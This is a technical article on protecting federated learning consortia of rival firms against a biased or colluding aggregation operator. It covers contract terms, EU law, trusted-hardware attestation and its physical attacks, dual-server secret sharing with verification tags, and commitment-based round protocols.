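Many researchers assume an honest server, often with good reason. Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection*, protect each participant even if all the others collude, but their main analysis assumes the server does not collude with them. They consider server collusion unlikely because large, heavily regulated institutions typically operate the servers. An appendix covers the case in which the server does collude.

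*Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (Kuehne-Schlinkert, 2026) makes a similar assumption for projects with five to fifty named organisations, such as manufacturers that train a quality-control model. It assumes that the server works "under a contractual and audit framework" and leaves malicious servers out of scope. Kuehne-Schlinkert, who works at the German company Katulu, presents this as the commercial reality of such projects.

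In *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022), which describes MELLODDY, Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues also argue that a participant has no real incentive to manipulate its training data as long as it needs a good model itself. By doing so, it can lose more accuracy than the others. For this reason, and because auditors had verified the code, they considered only adversaries that follow the protocol.

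A known company with assets, a reputation and a signed contract is much less likely to cheat than an anonymous phone user, because its partners can sue it and it probably wants to work with them again. An operator that has no use for the model gains little from biasing it. For a low-value project with such an operator, expensive safeguards may cost more than the bias they would prevent.

They are much weaker if the operator is A. Regulators of banks and hospitals look mainly at matters such as solvency, patient safety and data protection, and few would check the weights in a model average. Regulation therefore protects better against an operator that is curious about its rivals' data than against one that miscalculates in its own favour. Yıldırım and colleagues also analyse a setting in which each participant is an individual, who doesn't compete with the large institution that runs the server,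 whereas C and D compete with A. Even they write, when discussing methods in which the server adds noise for privacy, that a trusted server is "an assumption that does not hold in most real-world scenarios".

The threat of a lawsuit deters A only if C and D can find out what A did, and they cannot learn this from the announced average alone. A contract with no means of detection therefore relies almost entirely on A's honesty. A later section covers how large the penalty has to be when detection is unlikely.

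The argument from self-interest does not fit A well either, because A wants a lead over C and D and can get one in the last round without harming its own model.

The trust assumption can even give the operator another way to cheat. In Kuehne-Schlinkert's method, the server sends participants a small test calculation in each round and leaves out the updates of those it classifies as dishonest. Participants must do this calculation on an ordinary processor, because graphics chips can produce deviations as large as those from real tampering. The server therefore treats a wrong answer as tampering even if the participant blames its hardware. This rule is sensible if the server is honest, but if A ran the server, it could exclude D's update from the round by falsely announcing that D's answer was wrong, and D could not defend itself by blaming its hardware.

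### Three projects in the drug industry

Drug companies have published more than most about who does what in their joint projects. The table compares MELLODDY, TuneLab, and the first project of the AISB network, in which five companies trained OpenFold3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and the molecules bound to them.

| | MELLODDY | TuneLab | AISB's OpenFold3 project |
|---|---|---|---|
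| Participants | Ten drug companies | Companies that Lilly approves | Five drug companies |
| Who combines the updates | Owkin | Outside companies that Lilly selects | Apheris supplies the technology but doesn't state who runs the server |
| Does that body contribute data? | No | No, but Lilly supplies the original models | Apheris contributes none |
| Published checks | Outside security audit, review by every company, approval of later changes by three | No audit rights in the public information sheet | Each company vetted the software and could test the model on its own data |

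**MELLODDY** had the most extensive published checks. Oldenhof and colleagues report that the security firm Cirosec audited the whole platform, each drug company's own experts reviewed the findings and the code, and all partners signed off. After that, at least three drug companies had to review every code change before it went live. A second outside company, Kubermatic, ran the system that held the code and the digital certificates, so Owkin did not control everything.

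However, the reviewers were looking for security problems. They would have counted a change that leaked data as one, but they might not have counted a change to the weights. A code review also shows only which program the operator should run. To show that the operator runs it, a consortium needs other methods, such as protected hardware. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system of this kind, which is meant to keep its privacy guarantees even if the operator is untrustworthy.

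MELLODDY's masking limited Owkin more than the audit did. Its version of secure aggregation required all ten companies to stay connected, so it had no procedure for recovering from dropouts. If Owkin had left out one company's message, the masks would not have cancelled, and everyone would have received random numbers. The companies also added a common mask that Owkin did not know, so Owkin could not read even the total.

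In principle, Owkin could still have manipulated the model by adding a number to the masked total, and the number would have remained after the companies removed the masks. Owkin did not know the model, so it could not have predicted the effect of this change on its own. But a drug company that colluded with Owkin could have told it the common mask and which change to make.

A company can get disappointing results from such a project even when the aggregation is unbiased. Andrew Buchanan, a former AstraZeneca scientist, says in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026) that companies that contributed a lot of data to MELLODDY didn't gain much, and those that contributed a little gained more. One would expect this from honest averaging, since a company with little data has more to learn from the others. Oldenhof and colleagues also tested schemes that gave the companies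 more equal influence, but found that weighting by data size worked better for the joint model.

Lilly sponsors **TuneLab**, but its outside partners combine the updates, monitor the models and distribute them, according to Revvity Signals' information sheet *TuneLab-at-Revvity Federated Learning Program* (July 2026). Lilly still funds and leads the programme, chooses these partners, approves each applicant and signs an agreement with each one. Amsen reports that more than 600 companies applied and only about 50 had been accepted by April 2026.

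Two participants in such a programme may have no contract with each other, in which case neither could demand records directly from the other. Lilly also influences which data qualify. According to the April version of the sheet, Revvity Signals' *TuneLab at Revvity Federated Learning Program* (2026), Lilly would compare applicants' laboratory protocols with its own and decide whether the data were compatible. The July version includes a request for the protocols but omits this statement.

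TuneLab can still be a good deal for a small company. Fierce Biotech's *Eli Lilly invites biotechs to use its new AI platform* describes models that Lilly trained on years of its own research data, which a small company could not build alone. Lilly also benefits from better models, as its managers say openly. The danger is that a company gradually builds its research around these models and then finds it harder to leave or complain. Drug Discovery News notes that the programme positions Lilly's technology to become a standard across the industry.

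**The AISB project** guarded against omitted updates through its schedule. According to Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*, each round waited for all five drug companies, mainly so that everyone contributed equally. A missing update stopped the project for everyone instead of quietly reducing one company's influence. The companies could also compare the result with their own models on private data, and the members own the finished model. These measures don't reveal a small error in the average, but they make it harder to exclude a company or withhold the model from it.

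### What the law adds

The European Union's Data Governance Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty of neutrality on an operator. Since September 2023 it has applied to companies that provide "data intermediation services", which connect data holders with data users. These companies must notify a national authority, provide the service through a separate legal entity, give access on fair and non-discriminatory terms, and keep a log of their activity. They may not use the data for their own purposes. If A were subject to these rules, it could not run the server and train on the results within the same company.

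Most consortia fall outside the Act's definition, which requires a service for an undetermined number of data holders and users. The definition excludes services for a closed group, including collaborations established by contract. It also excludes services that transform data to add substantial value and license the result without creating a commercial relationship between the holders and the users. An operator that turns updates into a model could argue that this exclusion applies to it. The Act is therefore more relevant to an open platform that any company can join than to A, B, C and D.

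The rules may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving them into the Data Act, making the scheme voluntary, and requiring only functional separation instead of a separate legal entity. A consortium that wants these duties should copy them into its contract in full, because if the contract only referred to the law, the duties would change when the law did.

Competition law covers a different risk. Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements and coordination between companies that restrict competition, including exchanges of sensitive information through a third party. A neutral operator can also be liable. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a consultancy that had helped chemical producers run cartels although it did not sell chemicals.

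Model updates can be sensitive in this sense. Oldenhof and colleagues report that an attacker could tell from a single company's update, with more than 90% accuracy, whether the company had used a given compound in training, which could reveal its business strategy. If A receives unmasked updates from C and D, all the firms have a competition problem as well as a privacy problem. Using a neutral operator or masking the updates reduces the risk.

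Competition law does little for a firm whose only complaint is that the average was wrong. A miscalculation by A alone is not an exchange of information, so C and D would normally have to rely on their contract. A secret deal between A and B to weaken their rivals might itself be an illegal agreement, but C and D would first have to prove it existed. Competition law also discourages the simple safeguard of showing everyone all the updates so that they can check the sum themselves.

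### Terms to put in the contract

Kuo and colleagues found that contracts usually set out the training protocol. But the terms below determine whether a participant could show that the operator had broken it.

**The aggregation rule.** The contract should state the formula, the source of the weights, the deadline for updates, any filter with its threshold and reference data, and when each participant receives the model. It should also say who can change the rule. Requiring three of four signatures, as in the example above, stops A and B from changing it by themselves.

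**Logs.** The operator should record every message it receives and sends, with the time, weights, exclusions and software version. At least one other party should hold a copy, because A could edit the only one. Storage should be manageable. In an example from Apheris, five companies each send an update of about 2 GB per round, which comes to about 5,000 GB over 500 rounds. If the participants use masking, the log should contain the masked messages. An auditor can still add these up because the masks cancel. Unmasked logs would expose every company's data to anyone who obtained them.

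The logs should survive the end of the project by several years, since a biased model may only show itself in use.

**Audit.** The right to an audit should cover the arithmetic and the delivery of the model as well as security. It should also cover the participants' own databases, since A and B could overstate how much data they hold. An independent auditor can check these records without showing them to C and D. A participant should be able to request an audit without first proving that something is wrong, perhaps once a year and at its own expense if the auditor finds nothing.

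**Changes in the operator's interests.** Owkin's new shareholder and Apheris's new product show why a declaration of neutrality at the start isn't enough. The operator should have to report new investors, competing products and large contracts with individual participants. The other participants should then have the right to move the server to another operator, along with the current model, the logs and the software they need to continue.

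A participant that leaves should be able to take the latest model and its own records with it. Its past updates will remain in the joint model because they are hard to remove, so the contract should say whether the others may keep using that model.

Leaving also creates a privacy problem. The four updates in the example add up to 2. If D leaves and the other updates hardly change, the next round's total is about 3, and anyone who sees both totals can work out that D's update was about −1. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest allowing participants to join or leave only in groups, so that the difference doesn't reveal one company's update. Four firms are too few for this, but D could leave more safely between projects. The AISB network makes this easier because its members sign up for each project separately.

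## Running the aggregation in protected hardware or on several servers

Logs and audits can show what firm A did with the updates, but only afterwards. A consortium can also limit what A can do during the round. It can run the averaging program in a part of the processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change, or it can split the calculation between servers that different firms control.

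### Remote attestation

Protected hardware, which most papers call a trusted execution environment, encrypts a program's memory and blocks access by the rest of the machine and its administrators. Current server processors can protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs inside a real one), using SEV-SNP on AMD processors and TDX on Intel processors.

Remote attestation lets outsiders check which program is running there. If A owned the machine, a round would go like this:

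1. The four firms agree on the source code of the averaging program. Each firm builds the program and calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
2. A starts the program in a protected virtual machine, and the processor calculates the fingerprint of what A has loaded. This value is the measurement.
3. The program creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one in protected memory. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and the public key. Its signing key has a certificate from the manufacturer.
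4. C checks the signature and compares the measurement with its own fingerprint from step 1. If they match, C encrypts its update with the public key and sends it to A's machine.
5. The program decrypts the four updates, averages them and signs the result.

If A changed the weights in the program to 0.35 and 0.15, the measurement would no longer match, and C and D would refuse to send anything. A also can't read their updates, so it can't tell B to send 4.4.

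The guarantee has limits even when the hardware works perfectly. According to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), the technology protects the environment in which a program runs, not the program itself. If the agreed code contains an error that favours A, attestation will still succeed, because the machine is running the agreed code. A also controls everything outside the protected area, so it can withhold D's message or register a fifth participant. B can still overstate its data.

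### Google's system for keyboard models

Google uses protected hardware to train models for Gboard, the Android keyboard. In the system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones now encrypt their training examples and upload them instead of computing updates, and protected machines at Google do the training.

A key management service, which runs on a group of protected machines, holds the decryption keys. Before a phone uploads anything, it checks a public log for an entry covering the key service's software and for an access policy. The policy contains the complete training program and the fingerprints of the software that may run it. The phone ties its encrypted data to this policy, and the key service gives the decryption key only to machines whose attestation matches the policy. In large jobs, one machine runs the program and passes work to others after checking their attestation.

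The builds are reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical file. Without this, an auditor could not tell whether a fingerprint in the log came from the published code.

The key service also tracks each program's progress, and a program can release a result only if the service records the release at the same moment. In an example from Daly and colleagues, a program that releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206 can restart from its saved state after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one. They added this rule for privacy, because releasing results from the same round repeatedly could reveal more about the data. It would also hinder the attack that Wu and colleagues tested, in which the server restarts protected hardware to try different exclusions.

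The system has advantages besides privacy. For a Japanese-language model, it collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. The older system used data from only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones in 38 days, and it favoured phones that were often available. The new system can use every upload equally often in training. However, the largest model Google has trained this way has 10 million parameters, and Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need graphics processors.

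### Changes needed to guarantee fair weights

Google's published programs let auditors verify a privacy guarantee. But if A operated the same system for the four firms, some features that do not harm privacy would leave A a lot of room to bias the aggregation.

The most important limitation is that programs can load parameters at run time. The operator supplies these values, and the public log doesn't include them. This is safe for privacy because the published program can limit what it reveals, whatever values it loads. But if the program multiplies each update by a weight that it reads from a file, A could supply weights of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15. The program would then return 1.1, and the attestation would still be valid. The firms could prevent this by writing the weights into the published program. If the weights have to change between rounds, the program could accept only values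 that all four firms have signed, and include a fingerprint of them in its signed result.

Google's system also allows secret processing steps that apply to each user's data separately. A could use one to shrink C's update before the averaging, so the consortium should ban these steps.

A third change deals with missing updates. If A withheld D's update, the program would correctly average the other three and return 1.0. The program should therefore contain the list of participants and wait for all four updates, as in the AISB project, or at least name the included firms in its signed result.

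Google's program also outputs its results to the operator unencrypted, so A could still send C and D an outdated model. To prevent this, the program could encrypt the result separately for each firm and sign it together with the round number, so C would recognise an old model. A could still deliver C's copy late unless the program put all four copies in storage that every firm can read.

Google's phones check that a policy is in the log, where outsiders can inspect it, but the phone's owner has no say in its contents. Each of four firms can have a say by refusing to send updates under a policy it has not signed.

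A consortium could make all these changes in software, on current processors. But they are useless if A can forge the attestation.

### Physical attacks by the machine's owner

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech published an attack called TEE.fail. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, it lets someone with physical access to a server extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's newest protected hardware, using equipment that costs less than $1,000. The attack also undermines the protection on Nvidia's graphics processors, which a consortium with a large model would need. *Attestable Audit* (2026) notes that the keys at risk include those that sign attestation reports, so an attacker could forge the reports.

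Other researchers have found that an attacker doesn't need much money or time. Battering RAM, an earlier attack on protected cloud servers, used a device that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) needed only one brief visit to the machine and did the rest through software. On Intel's TDX, they made a virtual machine running a program of their choice pass attestation as a trusted one. They could also interfere with AMD's protected machines, but they report forging attestation only on Intel's.

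These attacks were demonstrated in laboratories, and a stranger would still have to get into a guarded data centre to use one. But A has the server in its own building and could practise for months. If it succeeded, it could read C's and D's updates and run a program that returns 1.1 while they saw a valid attestation for the honest program.

The manufacturers consider such attacks outside the scope of their products. AMD plans no mitigations, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel (2025) decided not to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for the earlier attacks, and its announcement about the newer one, *TEE.fail* (2025), left that position unchanged. Intel recommended a stronger memory protection mode against some attacks, including Battering RAM. But De Meulemeester and colleagues found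 that even in this mode, attackers can forge the measurement of a virtual machine that they start themselves, as A would.

A software update is unlikely to solve the problem. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the way current processors encrypt memory, and concludes that a fix requires new hardware. Manufacturers do fix other flaws. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* reports fixes for one that also requires physical access to exploit, although the company considered it out of scope too. Attestation reports include firmware versions, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the values to expect after another fix. C could therefore reject a machine with outdated firmware, but no firmware version would protect against TEE.fail.

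The manufacturers' position is reasonable for the cloud, where the provider has little to gain from a physical attack on a customer. The primer on SEV-SNP explains that the design trusts whoever hosts the machine not to tamper with the chips, even though it does not trust the same company's administrators and software. C and D can't safely trust A in this way, because A has a lot to gain from tampering.

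The obvious remedy is to have a neutral host house the machine. *Attestable Audit* recommends this and considers cloud providers natural candidates because they tightly control their data centres. A could still administer the project but would have no physical access to the hardware.

C and D would then need to know that they are connected to that machine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) explains that ordinary attestation provides no evidence of where a machine is. A could show the auditors a rented server in a data centre and run the actual rounds on a server in its basement. *Proof of Cloud* proposes adding a signed statement from a separate security chip that the cloud provider certifies. Alternatively, the organisation that owns a group of machines can vouch for them, as in *TEE Anchor*. Intel also advises users to find out who physically controls a machine, and says that owners can identify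 their machines by certificate.

Attackers may also be able to redirect a connection after a successful check. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into attacks in which a user verifies a genuine server but encrypts data for a different one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. A list of approved machines would make the basement server harder to pass off as genuine, but because of these attacks it would not be enough by itself.

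### Splitting each update between two servers

With several servers, the firms don't have to trust any single machine. Each firm splits its update into two numbers, called shares, that add up to the update. It generates the first share at random and subtracts it from the update to get the second, then sends one share to each server.

| Firm | Update | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
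| A | +2 | 17 | −15 |
| B | +2 | −31 | 33 |
| C | −1 | 40 | −41 |
| D | −1 | −22 | 21 |
| Sum | 2 | 4 | −2 |

The two sums add up to 2, so the average is 0.5. A real protocol calculates modulo a fixed number, as with masking, so that one server's shares reveal nothing about the updates. Dropouts are easier to handle than with masks between pairs of firms, because both servers can leave D out if its shares don't arrive.

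Splitting protects privacy but not the result. If server 1 announced 6.4 instead of 4, the total would be 4.4 and the average 1.1.

Zhou (2026), in *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning*, adds a check for this. One server does most of the adding, and the other generates its shares from a secret key that it has in common with each participant. A participant therefore uploads only one full-sized message, about as much as without any protection. The servers each contribute half of another key, which every participant receives. From this key, participants generate a new list of secret random numbers $k_1, \dots, k_d$ in each round, one for each of the $d$ values in the model. Participant $i$, whose values are $w_{i,1}, \dots, w_{i,d}$, then calculates a tag:

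$$b_i = \sum_{j=1}^{d} k_j\, w_{i,j} \bmod R_b$$

where $R_b$ is a large prime number. The servers add up the tags, which are also split into shares. Each participant applies the same formula to the announced total and compares the result with the sum of the tags. They match if the total is correct, because multiplying each update by $k$ and adding the results is the same as adding the updates and multiplying by $k$.

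In the four-firm example there is one parameter, and the secret number might be 7. The scheme needs whole numbers, so the firms multiply their updates by 10, which gives 20, 20, −10 and −10. The tags are 140, 140, −70 and −70, which add up to 140.

| | Total | Total × 7 | Sum of tags | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest servers | 20 | 140 | 140 | Passes |
| A server that doesn't know the 7 changes the total | 44 | 308 | 140 | Fails |
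| A server that knows the 7 changes the total and the tag | 44 | 308 | 308 | Passes |

Zhou proves that a server acting alone can forge a result with a probability of at most

$$\max\left(\frac{1}{R_b}, \frac{1}{R_w}\right)$$

where $R_w$ is the size of the number range for the model's values. If both are around four billion, which fits in 32 bits, the chance is about one in four billion. The tag is a single number however large the model is. With 20,000 parameters, a participant needs 18 milliseconds to prepare its messages and 9.5 to check the result. Both steps grow in proportion to the model, so 20 million parameters should take about 18 and 9.5 seconds.

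Zhou's scheme also covers the starting model, which participants normally have to accept from the server. To start from a random model, each server sends a random number, and the participants generate the model from both numbers.

Participants apply their own weights before they split their updates, so a server can't reduce C's weight separately. They learn the sum of the weights but not each other's weights, so the check would pass if A and B overstated how much data they have. It would also pass if either server left out D, because the total includes only participants whose messages both servers report. The other server's operator can at least confirm that it received D's message, and D has no such witness when A runs everything.

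### When a participant helps a server

The bound assumes that the two servers don't collude with each other or with any participant. Zhou states that verification becomes infeasible if a participant helps a server forge the model, and leaves that case out of scope.

This is a serious gap for the four firms, because every participant holds the key to the tags. If A also runs the main server, it knows the secret number 7. It can add 24 to the total and 24 × 7 = 168 to its part of the tag, which gives the last row of the table. The forgery succeeds every time, even if A's rival C runs the other server honestly, and the average becomes 1.1. An outside company running a server could do the same if B sent it the key. Zhou's scheme protects the result only if no participant runs a server or gives the key to a company that does. The honest firms' updates still remain secret as long as the two server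 operators don't cooperate.

*SealAgg* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three servers. Each participant hides two secret weighted sums of its values, similar to Zhou's tags, inside its update before encrypting it. The participant also adds a value that ties the message to its context, presumably so that nobody can reuse the message elsewhere. The servers add up this checking material along with the updates and do all the verification themselves, so participants can disconnect as soon as they have uploaded.

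This is convenient for phones, which may go offline at any moment. Four firms that are always available gain little from it, and they lose the chance to check the total themselves. If A had enough influence over them, the servers would report to C and D that everything was correct, even if it was not.

The second server's workload also affects who might agree to run it. In *TAPAS* (2026), one server handles the participants' inputs and the other has a lighter supporting role, which a university or an auditor could take on more easily than half of the whole calculation. If either server cheats after the two have begun to interact, the protocol identifies which one. In Zhou's scheme, participants learn only that the check has failed. This difference matters a lot to a consortium that wants to impose penalties.

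### Whether rivals can be relied on not to collude

Suppose A and B run the two servers. They can add their shares of C's update, 40 and −41, to get −1, and do the same for D's. They also control both parts of the total and of the tag, so they can announce any average they like and the check will pass. With a single server and masks between pairs of firms, A and B would have learned only that C's and D's updates add up to −2, so C and D have less privacy with these two servers than with one.

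Zhou considers it practical to assume that the servers won't collude, and suggests using two cloud providers, two separate administrative bodies, or servers in different countries, whose conflicting interests and contracts would keep them from colluding. Karakoç, Küpçü and Önen, in *Fault Tolerant and Malicious Secure Federated Learning*, argue that this assumption may be unrealistic in most cases, and designed protocols for a single server instead. Whether it is realistic depends on which firms run the servers. Two large cloud providers would risk their reputations for a small gain by colluding, whereas A and B are partners with a common interest in the fraud.

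Some new designs still assume that the servers follow the protocol and don't collude. *VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) lets registered members of a consortium take part anonymously, while two servers check that no update is too large. If an update fails this check, the evidence is the servers' matching signatures, which the public log verifies without repeating the check. If A and B ran the servers, they could reject honest updates from C and D whenever they could tell who had sent them. After enough rejections, the system would identify the sender as a repeat offender.

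If A and C run the servers, A has no reason to help C read B's updates, and C has no reason to help A read D's. It is better to choose one server operator from each camp than to draw two firms at random, because a random draw would pick partners (A and B, or C and D) a third of the time. But in Zhou's scheme, A could still forge the total by itself. Servers run by rivals therefore need a check whose secrets no server operator or its partner can learn, such as the single-server proofs in a later section.

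Hiring two outside companies doesn't guarantee that the servers are independent either. If A signs both contracts and its staff have the passwords for both accounts, A controls both servers. The operators need separate administrators, keys and contracts, and each camp should preferably choose one operator. Even then, the two companies could exchange their shares by email, and the protocol wouldn't reveal it. C and D can look for common owners and customers, but they can't test whether the companies are colluding.

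A consortium could also combine the two approaches. A and C could each run the agreed program in protected hardware on a complete set of encrypted updates, and the firms would accept a result only if both machines returned it. A could then not get 1.1 accepted by breaking into its own machine, because C's would still return 0.5. But A's machine would contain everyone's updates, and A could read them if it broke the protection. If each machine received only one share of every update, A would learn nothing about C's and D's updates from its own machine, but C's machine could not recalculate the total to check A's.

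## Fixing the rule, the participants and the inputs before aggregation

Protected hardware and split calculations limit what firm A can do with the updates once they arrive. But A can still withhold D's message before it reaches the calculation, and B can still tailor its update to what it knows about the others. The firms can prevent many of these abuses by fixing the rule, the list of participants and every firm's update before anyone sees another firm's numbers.

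### The order of a round

Lesaignoux and colleagues build their protocol around a public log. Participants and the operator can add entries, and anyone entitled to check the round can read them, but nobody can change or delete one. For the four firms, the procedure could look like this:

1. The firms publish the rule. All four sign a log entry with the formula, the weights, the deadline, the minimum attendance and any filter, including its threshold and a fingerprint of its reference data.
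2. Each firm registers its identity by giving the others a public key, which they use to check its signatures.
3. At the start of a round, each firm logs a fingerprint of the model it is about to train.
4. Each firm trains and logs a commitment to its update before the deadline. It signs the commitment together with the project's name and the round number.
5. The firms close the list. All four sign the list of commitments that arrived in time.
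6. Only now does each firm send the server its update, with the secret number that opens its commitment.
7. The server averages the updates on the closed list and logs the result.

The firms fix the rule first because A could otherwise tailor it to the updates. Suppose a filter gives the four firms similarity scores of 0.95, 0.93, 0.91 and 0.89. If A picks the threshold after seeing these scores, it can exclude D alone by choosing 0.90. The firms can agree on a fixed threshold or a formula for it, such as the average score, as long as A has no choice left once the updates are in.

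The firms should exchange their public keys directly, perhaps when they sign the contract. If A distributed the keys, it could give C a key it had generated itself, claim the key was D's, and sign messages in D's name.

The round number in each signature stops A from reusing D's round 40 update in round 41. The rule also has to limit each firm to one submission per round. If members want to stay anonymous, Lesaignoux and colleagues suggest group signatures, which show that a message comes from a group member without revealing which one. A variant can still reveal whether the same member signed twice in a round.

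Lesaignoux and colleagues name a blockchain as the typical public log, but add that a broadcast channel is enough for participants that know each other and check the operator together. Four firms can each keep a copy of the log. Every entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry would alter every later hash. When the firms close a list, they also sign the latest hash and compare signatures, so A can't show one version of the log to C and another to D.

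### Commitments

A commitment is a published value that fixes a secret number without revealing it. Lesaignoux and colleagues use Pedersen commitments, which have the form

$$c = m\,G + o\,H$$

Here $m$ is the number the firm commits to, and $o$ is a random secret number called the opening. $G$ and $H$ are public points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can quickly calculate $mG$ from $m$, but nobody knows a practical way to recover $m$ from $mG$. To open the commitment, the firm reveals $m$ and $o$, and the others check that the formula gives $c$.

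Pedersen commitments have two important properties:

- **Hiding.** The commitment reveals nothing about $m$, because for every possible value of $m$ there is some $o$ that gives the same $c$. Even unlimited computing power would not help A to read C's update from its commitment.
- **Binding.** The firm cannot open the same commitment to a different number. If it could open $c$ both as $m$ with $o$ and as $m'$ with $o'$, then $(m - m')\,G = (o' - o)\,H$, and the firm would know which multiple of $G$ equals $H$. Finding this multiple is infeasible.

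Binding therefore depends on who chose the two points. The firms again multiply their updates by 10 to get whole numbers. Suppose A secretly sets $H = 4G$ and tells B. B commits to 20 with $o = 10$, which gives $20G + 40G = 60G$. B can later open this commitment as 44 with $o = 4$, because $44G + 16G$ is also $60G$. The firms should derive both points from an agreed public text by a fixed procedure, so that nobody can choose them.

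In Lesaignoux and colleagues' protocol, a participant makes one commitment per parameter. A commitment takes about 29 bytes on the curve they use, so an update with 20 million parameters needs about 580 MB of commitments, compared with 80 MB for the update itself at four bytes per parameter.

A firm can instead hash its whole update together with a long random number and log only the 32-byte result. The random number prevents A from testing a guess at C's update by hashing it. A hash is enough to stop B from changing its update later, but Pedersen commitments can also be added up. The sum of the four commitments is a commitment to the sum of the updates, so the total can be checked without opening any of the four.

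### What B can still do

B's update of 4.4 worked because A had told B that the other three updates added up to 0. Now B has to commit to its update while it can see only the others' commitments, which reveal nothing about their updates. If B commits to 20 and then learns the other updates, it cannot switch to 44.

This works only if no firm opens its commitment early. In the protocol of Lesaignoux and colleagues, the operator receives the openings and sees all the updates in plain form. If C and D sent their openings along with their commitments, and B submitted last, A could read C's and D's updates and tell B what to commit to. So step 6 has to come after step 5.

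Even with this order, B can exploit the fact that commitments can be added. It waits for the other three and publishes

$$c_B = 44\,G - c_A - c_C - c_D$$

At this point, B does not know which number it has committed to. Once the others open their commitments, A tells B their numbers and openings, and B can calculate its own. The total will be 44, and the average 1.1, whatever C and D submitted. To prevent this, every firm should have to prove, when it commits, that it knows the number it is committing to. The protocol of Lesaignoux and colleagues includes a suitable zero-knowledge proof as an optional extension. They added it to show that an update has the right size even if the operator colludes with the sender, but a firm can produce it only if it knows the committed values. The four firms should make the proof compulsory and tie each one to the identity of the firm that produces it.

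Once A has told B the others' updates, B can also refuse to open its commitment and blame a crash. If the firms then repeat the round with new commitments, B knows roughly what the others will send and can commit to 44. A repeated round should therefore reuse the old commitments. The contract should also penalise a firm that commits but doesn't open, for example by making it forfeit a deposit.

Commitments are much weaker against an attacker that uses earlier rounds. Real updates often change gradually, so B can guess the others' total from the previous round. Suppose the other three updates added up to 0 in round 10, and B, expecting the same total, commits to 4.4 in round 11. If their total in round 11 is −0.1, the average is (4.4 − 0.1)/4 = 1.075, close to the 1.1 B wanted. The dictator attack of Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri also relies on the previous round, so committing first would not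 stop it. A limit on the size of updates would help more.

However, the commitment does preserve evidence, because B's signed entry fixes the 4.4 and A and B can't later agree to claim a different value. An auditor can open the commitment, repeat B's training on B's data, and check whether the result is close to 4.4.

If the firms also mask their updates, they would send the masked versions in step 6 and keep the openings for an auditor. A would then never see an individual update from C or D, but the firms would need another way to check that each masked message contains the number its sender committed to.

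### Omissions that look like dropouts

If D's commitment is on the closed list, A can't leave out D's update unnoticed. In the protocol of Lesaignoux and colleagues, anyone who checks a round first collects every valid commitment that arrived before the deadline, then rejects any proof that omits one. To exclude the update, A therefore has to keep D's commitment off the log or claim later that D never sent its opening.

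To the other firms, both look like a failure at D's end. *FOVA* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for checking the server's sum, guarantees an authentic result when everyone takes part. It has to relax that guarantee once it allows dropouts, because nobody can tell a deliberate omission from a real dropout.

*Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023), a masking protocol for long training runs, limits how far a server can exploit this. A small, randomly chosen group of participants helps the server remove the masks. The helpers sign lists of who is online, compare them, and refuse to help if too few participants are listed. A dishonest server can still choose whose updates count, as long as it includes the minimum number of participants. If the minimum is three firms out of four, A can leave out D in every round. The protocol also requires fewer than a third of the helpers to be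 dishonest, and A and B are half of the firms.

Cryptography therefore can't settle who is to blame for one missing update, but four firms that know each other have some simple remedies.

**Receipts and forwarding.** When D submits something, A returns a signed receipt with the fingerprint of the message, the round number and the time. If no receipt arrives, D still has time before the deadline to send the message through C, which records that it forwarded it. D encrypts the message for A, so C can't read it. To excuse a missing submission, A would then have to claim that its connections to both D and C failed at once. The receipt also protects an honest A if D sends nothing and then complains.

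Each firm should also be able to submit log entries through any of the others, because if A's server were the only route, A would decide which entries arrived in time. Late commitments do little harm while every update is still secret, so the firms can accept any that arrive before all four have signed the closed list.

**Minimum attendance.** The firms can also agree in advance how many updates a round needs.

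| Rule | What A can do to D | Effect of a real outage |
|---|---|---|
| All four firms must deliver | Nothing without stopping the round | Stops the round for everyone |
| Any three are enough | Leave D out every time | Costs the missing firm its influence on that round |
| Any three are enough, but each firm may miss at most 5 rounds in 100 | Leave D out five times | Stops training after the firm's fifth miss |

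The AISB project used the strictest rule, which suits organisations that are almost always available but lets any firm, including B, stop the project. The third rule limits the bias and tolerates a few outages. If A leaves out D in five rounds, the average in those rounds rises from 0.5 to 1.0, but the mean over all 100 rounds rises only to 0.525, a twentieth of the increase A could get without the limit. A would probably save its five omissions for the end, when no later rounds can undo them, so the final rounds should require all four firms.

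Repeated absences are stronger evidence than a single one. If D's connection really fails in one round out of 50, and the failures are independent, the chance that D misses at least five of the next 20 rounds is about 1 in 26,000. An independent log of connections would help show whether D's equipment or A's server was at fault.

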